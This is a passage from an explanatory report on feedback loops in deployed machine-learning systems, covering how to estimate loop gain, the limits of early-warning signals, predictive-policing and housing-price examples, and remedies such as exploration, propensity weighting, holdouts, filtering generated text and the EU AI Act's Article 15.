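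As a feedback loop's gain approaches one, the variance of its output and the correlation between successive cycles both rise. Suppose each cycle multiplies the existing disturbance by *g* and adds an independent random shock with variance *v*. The variance of the output settles at *v*/(1 − *g*²), and the correlation between successive cycles is *g*.

| Loop gain | Share of a disturbance left after 5 cycles | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance | Correlation between successive cycles |
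|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50 | 0.99 |

The correlation equals the gain only if the shocks are independent, which they rarely are. In the earlier example of newsy pages, the correlation was 0.95 and the gain only 0.10. A rising correlation is also ambiguous. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and correlation can both rise in a purely linear system when the outside noise changes.

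In a self-negating loop, the variance rises as the gain approaches −1, but the correlation falls towards −1, so an engineer who looked only for rising correlation would miss the growing swings.

Even under ideal conditions, these signs take many cycles to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, engineers would need data from about 430 cycles before the rise and 430 after it. Each of those periods would last about 14 months for a daily loop and 36 years for a model retrained monthly.

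Engineers can learn about recovery much faster by adding noise to live predictions, as described earlier, and tracking its effects for longer. If 1.25 points of a 10-point disturbance remain after three cycles in January and 5.12 points remain in June, the gain has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

### How well the signals work in other fields

Field and laboratory experiments support the idea that recovery slows under stress. In *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*, researchers cleared small patches of seagrass on the coast of Mauritania. The patches recovered six times more slowly high on the shore, where the plants dry out more, than lower down, but the two zones also differed in other ways, such as how much sediment built up. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that yeast populations recovered from disturbances more slowly as conditions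 approached a tipping point.

Predicting a collapse from ordinary records has proved much harder. Gsell (2016) examined five freshwater ecosystems and found some warnings several years before a sudden change, but the indicators varied in reliability and often disagreed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested such indicators on plankton records from nine lakes. Most performed no better than chance, even though the researchers chose the data processing most favorable to them. Only four of the 18 plankton communities met the criteria for a critical transition, the kind of change the theory describes, which may partly explain the poor results.

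In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five honey bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. They measured how well each indicator separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
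|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in colonies that survived. The simplest indicator, the mean temperature, did best. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but simulations by Proverbio and colleagues suggest that more hives would not solve the main problem. They found no lasting significant signal in one year of simulated data at any sampling rate. Even with frequent sampling, the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant.

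A warning also doesn't show what kind of change is coming. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' scores in mathematics practice, most of the apparent false alarms preceded a major change in performance rather than a dropout.

Some transitions give no such warning. A large shock can push a system into another state, and conditions can change too quickly for a gradual rise in variance to appear. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe systems that recover faster as a transition approaches, which makes variance and correlation fall. Sudden changes are a particular problem for deployed models, because engineers can alter the gain in a single release. For example, when another team at a search company starts using a classifier's output, a new loop appears immediately. Engineers should remeasure the gain after every such change instead of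 waiting for a trend.

The choice of measurement can also hide a signal. In the earlier pair of coupled models, an engineer who monitored only the difference between the two outputs would see disturbances vanish within a few cycles, even as the models' shared error kept growing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows more generally that stable variation can mask a growing instability, and concludes that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

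### Testing the gain rule on predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past records to decide where to send patrols. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) cites work by Ensign et al. on how these patrols change the data that later direct them. Ensign et al. model the records as coloured balls in an urn.

Suppose an urn starts with ten balls for district A and ten for district B. The police draw a ball at random, patrol the district it represents and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for that district. They learn nothing about crime in the other district.

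Suppose patrols discover crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would send 55% of them to A. In the urn model, A's share instead approaches 100%, because its slight advantage compounds as more balls lead to more visits, which add more balls. Ensign et al. also proposed a correction to the input data that prevents this.

The concentration can take a very long time. Without random variation, A's share would reach two-thirds after about 8,400 visits, but 90% only after about 50 million. If patrols discovered crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, A's share would reach 90% after about 4,800 visits. Chance also matters, especially early on. Even if both districts had the same crime rate, A's share would typically settle about 11 percentage points above or below one half.

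The gain rule gives a surprising result here. Let *p* be A's share of the balls, *N* the total number of balls, and *a* and *b* the discovery rates. After one visit, the expected share is

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)/(*N* + 1),

so the local gain, which is the slope of this expression, is

1 + (1 − 2*p*)(*a* − *b*)/(*N* + 1).

With 1,000 balls and discovery rates of 12% and 10%, the gain is about 1.00001 when A has 20% of the balls, exactly 1 when it has half, and about 0.99999 when it has 80%. The gain drops below one as soon as A passes the halfway point, even though A's share is still rising towards 100%. The small difference in crime rates keeps pushing A's share up, and a gain so close to one barely limits the effect.

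No realistic experiment could distinguish this loop's gain values from one, so the upper confidence limit would be above one at every stage. An alarm based on that limit would work, but an alarm that required an estimated gain above one would be useless.

### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

In the urn model, police record only the crimes they discover. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) studied a system that relied mainly on crimes reported by the public. The system predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013.

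Each day, officers in each division received a map of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The areas came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, and the officers didn't know which. The analysis covered 510 days across the three divisions.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm and analyst days in the racial or ethnic mix of people arrested. On algorithm days, total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests within the target areas roughly doubled, but the algorithm had chosen places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

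| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's areas | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's areas |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial could detect immediate effects of following the algorithm instead of an analyst, but not feedback that builds up over time, because the two methods alternated in the same places. Any change in crime records caused by the algorithm's patrols would also have reached the analyst, and vice versa, as in an A/B test with shared training data. The trial also had no group without targeted patrols, so any bias common to both methods would cancel out of the comparison.

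The results don't contradict the urn model, because they concern a different return link. If the algorithm had learned from arrests, the additional arrests in its target areas would have entered its data and could have led to more patrols there. Reports from the public don't automatically increase with patrols. They may even decrease, since crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrolling on algorithm days, which would make the feedback self-negating. But this estimate was imprecise, and the trial did not establish that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analyst did. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for systems that use arrests or target crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

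### When falling error is a warning

A model's error can fall because the world has moved towards its predictions. Khritankov simulated this with a model that estimates house prices. In the simulation, some buyers and sellers ignore the estimate, while others settle on a price close to it. The sale prices are then added to the next model's training data.

Over the rounds, the model explained more of the variation in prices it had not been trained on. The share approached 100% when enough users followed the estimates closely. A simple linear model was less accurate than a more flexible one at first, but overtook it after several rounds. Prices had become easier for a simple model to predict because they increasingly came from its own estimates.

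A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the share of sales that follow the estimate, and let their prices scatter around it with a variance of *s* times the model's current squared error *e*. The other sales have a squared error of *v*. If each model trains only on new sales and its estimates are right on average, the next squared error is

*pse* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

With *p* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.3, the error settles at 38% of *v*, although the model has learned nothing more about houses. The gain for the estimates themselves is *p*, because raising every estimate by 1% would raise 70% of prices by the same amount, and so raise the next model's estimates by about 0.7%. If everyone follows the estimates and *s* is below one, the error falls to zero and the gain is one. The model would then look perfect, but nothing would bring its estimates back towards the prices people would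 otherwise have paid.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, prove conditions under which a model's errors either shrink to zero or spread without limit. They simulated both outcomes and a third in which the errors hardly changed.

| Share who follow the prediction (*p*) | Scatter around it (*s*) | Result in the simulation | *ps* |
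|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Errors shrink towards zero | 0 |
| 100% | 3 | Errors spread without limit | 3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | Errors stay about the same | 0.09 |

The simplified calculation agrees with all three results. The experiments used only synthetic data and linear models, so they show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does. Both papers call shrinking errors a "positive feedback loop", which here means that users follow the predictions, not that disturbances grow.

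Users may also follow a model more closely as it appears to improve. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models a market in which feedback makes an algorithm underestimate its own error and sellers rely on it too much. Sale prices in this market can eventually become unrelated to what buyers would have wanted without the algorithm.

Khritankov suggests retraining a simple baseline model alongside the main one and treating an unexplained improvement in the baseline as a warning. A calmer housing market could also make prices easier to predict, so engineers should compare the error on sales where people saw the estimate with the error on similar sales where nobody did. If the error falls only on sales where people saw the estimate, feedback is the more likely explanation. In the simplified calculation, a 62% fall in squared error implies a gain of at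 least 0.62, and the true gain was 0.7.

Error does not fall in every feedback loop. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite research in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model's false-positive rate rose after it trained on the resulting data.

### Falling diversity and gaps between groups

A runaway loop can make one output swing more widely over time while making outputs as a whole less varied. For example, a recommender might show everyone the same few videos even as the most popular video changes every week. Engineers therefore need to measure diversity across items or users separately from variance over time.

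Counting distinct items often misses a loss of diversity. Suppose a platform has 100 videos with equal shares of views, and one of them then rises to 50% while the others split the rest equally. A better measure is the effective number of items, 1/Σ*q*ᵢ², where *q*ᵢ is item *i*'s share of views. It falls from 100 to about 4, while the count of videos watched stays at 100.

A change in the mix of users can also be a sign. Pagan and colleagues note that when a speech recogniser loses non-native speakers, the loss can be hard to detect, because the remaining data come only from native speakers. Suppose 90% of users are native speakers with an error rate of 5%, and the rest have an error rate of 25%. The average is 7%. If all the non-native speakers leave, it falls to 5%, and the system appears to have improved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that sampling loops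 like this one change the data only after a delay, so a short test may miss them.

Low diversity doesn't measure the gain. An editor who promotes one video can cause the same drop without any feedback, and so can a major news event, for a few days. Comparing people exposed to the model with people who haven't been can help rule out such events.

A widening gap between exposed and unexposed groups is still not enough to show runaway amplification. The ratio of successive increases gives a rough gain, as with the right-leaning news continuations. If the groups start out equal, gaps of 4, 6 and 7 points (increases of 4, 2 and 1) suggest a gain of 0.5. Gaps of 4, 8.8 and 14.6 points (increases of 4, 4.8 and 5.8) suggest a gain of about 1.2, which would mean the loop is running away.

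This calculation assumes that the model's direct effect stays constant and that the unexposed group is fully separate, with its own data. Its result is also imprecise. If each gap in the first example had a standard error of half a point, the ratio of the last two steps would have a standard error of nearly 0.5. Engineers would need much larger groups or more cycles to exclude a gain of one.

### Which signs can carry a number

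| Sign | Can it give a value for the gain? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a randomised disturbance | Yes, with a confidence interval | Effects that reach the comparison group |
| Growth of the gap with an unexposed group | Roughly | A direct effect that changes over time |
| Falling error where people saw the predictions | At most a lower bound | Outcomes that became easier to predict for other reasons |
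| Rising correlation between cycles | Only if outside shocks are independent | External drift |
| Rising variance | No | A noisier environment |
| Falling diversity | No | Editorial choices or outside events |

Rising variance or falling diversity can justify running an experiment sooner, but neither proves that the gain is above one. Their absence doesn't justify skipping the experiment. If engineers can't run one, they should treat the gain as unknown rather than low.

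## Weakening a loop while the model stays in service

Engineers who find a loop gain near or above one can weaken the outward link, the return link, or the update that turns new data into the next model, all while keeping the model in service. Some of these remedies require more resources than others, and some only slow the loop without changing where it ends up.

### Random exploration

Exploration weakens the outward link by showing some items for reasons other than a high score. Suppose a recommender has a loop gain of 0.9, and engineers start filling a random 10% of its slots regardless of score. A change in an item's score now affects only 90% of exposure, so the gain falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the multiplier falls from 10 to 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

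This calculation assumes that people respond to the other 90% of slots as before, in proportion to exposure, and that no feedback bypasses the slots. It also assumes that records from random slots carry as much weight in training as records from other slots. If people click on random items half as often and the next model learns only from the average click, random slots supply about 5% of the data, so the gain is 0.85 and the multiplier is 6.8. If the original assumptions hold, a loop with a gain of 1.2 would need more than a sixth of its exposure randomised to become stable.

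Large platforms usually explore less crudely. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved slots for new and little-watched videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided both users and videos between the two experimental arms, and stopped promoting a video once it had enough positive responses. Compared with the control arm, 48% more videos then gained over 10,000 positive responses within three months. They did not measure loop gain, but the result suggests that the ordinary recommender had been holding back many videos that people would like.

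Exploration can have little immediate effect on engagement. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a loss of 0.05% in overall engagement from exploring a pool of roughly ten million new videos. Su and colleagues argue that exploration eventually makes up for such losses, because hiding a random part of the catalogue from users for four weeks reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the reduction grew over time. But adding obscure videos may have a smaller effect than removing randomly chosen ones.

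Exploration can also have no detectable effect. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested it on the video feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao by adding random items from categories that users had not seen recently. Users encountered 0.12% more new categories and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. They then tried items that the ranking model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but never shown. With these items, users encountered 3.5% more new categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end.

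The second method increases variety but may not lower the gain, because it uses the model's own scores to choose which items get another chance. If the model scores an item too highly, the error can also reach users through this method. An engineer who measured only variety could therefore wrongly conclude that the loop had weakened.

### Exposure caps and human review

An exposure cap limits how far a single prediction can raise an item's visibility. Suppose a search engine with a loop gain of 0.9 ignores any rise in a page's score beyond 3 points. An error of 10 points then returns as 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points instead of 9, but an error of 2 points still returns as 1.8, because the cap doesn't lower the gain for errors below 3 points. If the gain were 1.2, small errors would still grow, but only to 3.6 points. The drawback is that the cap also holds back a page that has suddenly become important,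 such as a report on an earthquake.

Ranking systems can also correct for how much exposure an item has already had. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) tests such a correction in a simulated public vote on local projects, where early popularity could otherwise decide which proposals people see. It also limits how quickly voters can reject proposals. But equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal results. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that sellers can earn different incomes from the same exposure, depending on the context.

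Human review weakens the outward link only if reviewers sometimes depart from the model's prediction. If the prediction determines the decision in 70% of cases, and reviewers decide the rest as they would have without it, a gain of 0.9 falls to 0.63. If the prediction determines the decision in 95% of cases, the gain is still about 0.86. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that a judge's involvement reduces the influence of a model used in bail decisions, but this is their judgement, not a measured effect.

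How often reviewers agree with the model is a poor measure of its influence, since they might have made the same decisions without it. Hospitals or courts could hide the prediction in a random sample of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. Even then, reviewers may have absorbed the model's bias from earlier cases, as participants did in the experiment with sad and happy faces.

### Holdouts and the cost of isolation

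A permanent holdout can supply training data from outside the loop as well as measure a model's effect. If a developer trains only on a holdout of 5% of users, the gain through training data falls to zero, but sampling error is about 4.5 times as large as with everyone's records. As a compromise, the developer can give the holdout 20% of the total training weight, which lowers a gain of 0.9 to 0.72.

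In medicine, a holdout means some patients go without the care the model would have recommended. Holdouts on social platforms raise fewer ethical problems but are easily contaminated. For example, posts shared from personalised feeds contaminated Twitter's holdout.

A platform can prevent much of this contamination by giving the holdout its own creators as well as its own viewers. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting losses on a large short-video platform. They used the same algorithm everywhere, so any difference came from the isolation. In a group with 10% of viewers, reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% cut viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the loss was 29.8%. Losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

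A larger platform doesn't necessarily avoid this loss. In one mathematical case that Shen and colleagues consider, keeping 10% of a pool of 10,000 videos lowers the expected quality of a viewer's best match by 24%, while keeping 10% of a million lowers it by 16%. But if a few exceptional matches are far better than the rest, the percentage loss is the same at any size. Training on an isolated holdout can replace the bias from feedback with a different one, because the holdout's members choose from a poorer catalogue.

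### Weighting records by their chance of being observed

Developers can also use everyone's records and correct for the model's influence on which records exist. Propensity weighting, the method behind the earlier correction for untreated patients, divides each record by the chance that the platform would observe it. Suppose a platform shows video A to 90 of 100 users and video B to 10, and half of those who see each video like it. The raw totals are 45 likes for A and 5 for B, and dividing them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 50 for each. Extra exposure no longer raises a video's total, so the gain through this route is zero.

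Weighting adds noise because each like for B now counts as ten. If B's chance of being shown had been one in 1,000, a single like would count as 1,000. Weighting also needs the overlap discussed earlier, which random exploration provides by giving every item a known chance of appearing. Weighting doesn't help if exposure changes people's tastes, because the additional likes are then real and will still feed back.

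The correction for predictive policing uses the same idea. In the urn model described earlier, patrols discover crime on 12% of visits to district A and 10% of visits to B, yet A's share of patrols approaches 100%. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proposes drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a ball for that discovery only if the second ball represents the other district. If 90% of patrols go to A, this discards 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in B.

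Let *p* be A's share of the balls. The chance of adding a ball is *p* × 0.12 × (1 − *p*) for A and (1 − *p*) × 0.10 × *p* for B. Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so new balls arrive in the ratio 12 to 10 and A's share approaches the correct figure of 55%. With 1,000 balls, the local gain at that share is still about 0.99995. The correction works mainly by removing the constant push towards A, so it would be hard to detect from the gain alone.

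Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, using data from Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the correct share for the busier one was 56.7%. Results varied greatly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct share once it was applied. They were still noisy, partly because the method discards at least half of all discoveries when the districts have similar crime rates. Weighting the discoveries instead would keep them all.

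Including crimes reported by the public in the data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the 12% and 10% example, giving reports and discoveries equal weight brings A's share to 57% instead of 55%. The correction also assumes that recorded crime follows actual crime. If officers record more offences in one district for the same amount of crime, the system's predictions will reflect that difference in recording.

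### Causal adjustment in recommenders

Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice. Once a user has seen an item, its chance of appearing again is zero, and ordinary propensity weighting fails. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes CAFL, which fills these gaps with ratings from times when the item could have appeared. CAFL provably removes the bias on average if users' ratings don't depend on when they see an item or on what else the system recommends. Handling changing tastes would require a more complicated version.

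In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. CAFL also made recommendations less alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but more alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' design. Training on randomly chosen ratings also made them more alike in that second simulation, which suggests that feedback hadn't caused the similarity. Removing a loop's bias therefore doesn't always remove the symptom that made engineers suspect the loop.

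Few remedies have been tested in a way that could reveal such problems. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining or with live users. They also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after many rounds.

### Filtering generated text

For language models, developers can weaken the return link by removing generated text before training. In the earlier crawl of 1,000 pages, models wrote 250. A detector that catches 72.5% of generated pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones would leave 69 generated pages and 716 human ones, reducing the generated share from 25% to about 9%. If the filter catches a developer's own text at the same rate and the next model responds in proportion to that text's share of the training data, the developer's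 loop gain falls by about two-thirds.

The average error rate can hide harm to particular groups of writers. Suppose people writing in a second language produced 75 of the 750 human pages, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of their pages but only 2.8% of the rest. The filter removes 15 of their pages and 19 of the others, so the overall false-positive rate is still 4.5%. The next model learns less from second-language writers, and retraining the detector on the filtered text may make it even more likely to flag them. Developers should measure false positives separately for different dialects and groups of writers.

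Developers can avoid this problem for text they generate themselves by recording where it came from. Xie and Hu recommend logging how each generated item was produced, including the model's settings and the filters applied. These logs don't cover text that other people publish. Watermarks could help a developer find and remove its own model's text, but this wouldn't reduce the influence of other companies' models.

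### Smaller and rarer updates

Developers can also change how they update the model with new data. Suppose they retrain a model monthly, its loop gain is 0.9, and an outside event permanently raises the data by 1 point. The table compares five ways of updating the model, using the earlier mean-estimation example.

| Method | Gain per update | Months to half the full effect | Full effect on the model |
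|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining every month | 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 points |
| Moving halfway to the new model every month | 0.95 | 13.5 | 10 points |
| Full retraining every two months | 0.9 | 13.2 | 10 points |
| 20% of training weight on reserved human data | 0.72 | 2.1 | 2.9 points |
| Penalty that pulls the model halfway to a fixed reference | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 points |

Smaller and less frequent updates only delay the same result. Retraining less often doesn't change how strongly people react to each model or how strongly the next model responds to those reactions. At a gain of 1.5, the loop would still run away, but more slowly. The delay may still help if engineers use it to measure the loop or prepare another remedy.

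Reserved human data and a fixed reference change the result, but they also make the model less accurate. In the earlier regularisation example, the penalty makes the model rise only half as much as the data. Reserved data also become outdated, so developers need to replace them with new human data from outside the loop. Xie and Hu suggest limiting generated data to 10% or less for medical, legal and financial tasks, but give no experiment to support this. Regularisation that penalises distance from the previous model, instead of from a fixed reference, is just another way to make smaller updates.

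Smaller updates can stabilise a self-negating loop. If each update moves a fraction η of the way to the newly trained model, the gain becomes 1 − η(1 − *g*). If *g* is −1.5, the loop is stable as long as η is below 2/2.5, or 0.8. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) derives a similar limit for neural networks that help control machines. Stopping updates altogether is not always the safe choice. In a simulation of a joint like those in powered exoskeletons, a network that kept learning in small, limited steps stayed on course, while one with fixed parameters did not. Without the limit on step size, the learning network overreacted.

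Less frequent updates can also help when the effects of a change take time to appear. In the earlier example of delayed corrections, each correction equalled 80% of the disturbance observed two cycles before, and the swings grew. If engineers waited three cycles between corrections, each one would respond to the result of the last and leave only 20% of the disturbance. Waiting also helps if people react strongly to a new model at first and then return to their old habits, provided developers train on the later records.

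### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from sudden faults, but like any short test it can miss most of a strong loop's effect. A small stage also barely tests the return link if the company trains on all users' data together.

Rolling back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did within days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, restores the model's parameters but not its environment. For example, people still follow the accounts they followed while the faulty model was running, and that model's records stay in the training data. Suppose the faulty model raised some behaviour in the data by 10 points for one week, and the next model trains on four weeks of records that include that week. If the next model reproduces 90% of any shift in its training data, it will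 bring back about 2.3 points of the increase (0.9 × 10/4). Companies should record which model version influenced each item of data so that they can remove or down-weight the affected items after a rollback.

### Choosing a response

Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for deciding how much intervention a model needs, based on strength and impact. Strength is how much deploying the model changes the data it is later trained or tested on. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast has a low impact in this sense because it doesn't alter the hurricane, even though it can save many lives. The table gives their example and suggested response for each combination.

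| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks: monitor for external drift | Shop stock forecasts: monitor and retrain automatically | One-time market exploit: redesign by hand |
| Medium | Music recommendations: retrain repeatedly | Online-shop recommendations: optimise for long-term value | Bail decisions: sample under-represented groups more |
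| High | Computer-game characters: learn from players' reactions | Surge pricing: look for a stable equilibrium | Credit scoring: redesign around borrowers' financial health |

They group these cells into three zones. Monitoring is enough when feedback strength is low and impact is low or medium. Automated methods can manage cases with medium or high strength and low impact. Every high-impact case needs human governance, even if the feedback is weak. No zone covers medium- or high-strength cases with medium impact, which include online shops and surge pricing.

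The matrix is a useful starting point because it keeps engineers from dismissing a weak loop that has severe consequences. But the ratings are subjective, and strength as defined here leaves out how much the changed data alter the model's later outputs. Estimating the loop gain is a better way to judge whether the feedback could grow out of control.

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release will have to design them to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They will also have to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the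 Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 15 sets no maximum gain and doesn't prescribe how to measure it. Its wording may also not cover some loops. The newsy classifier's parameters stay fixed even though its outputs change its inputs, so a similar system in a high-risk field might not count as one that continues to learn, even if its gain were above one.
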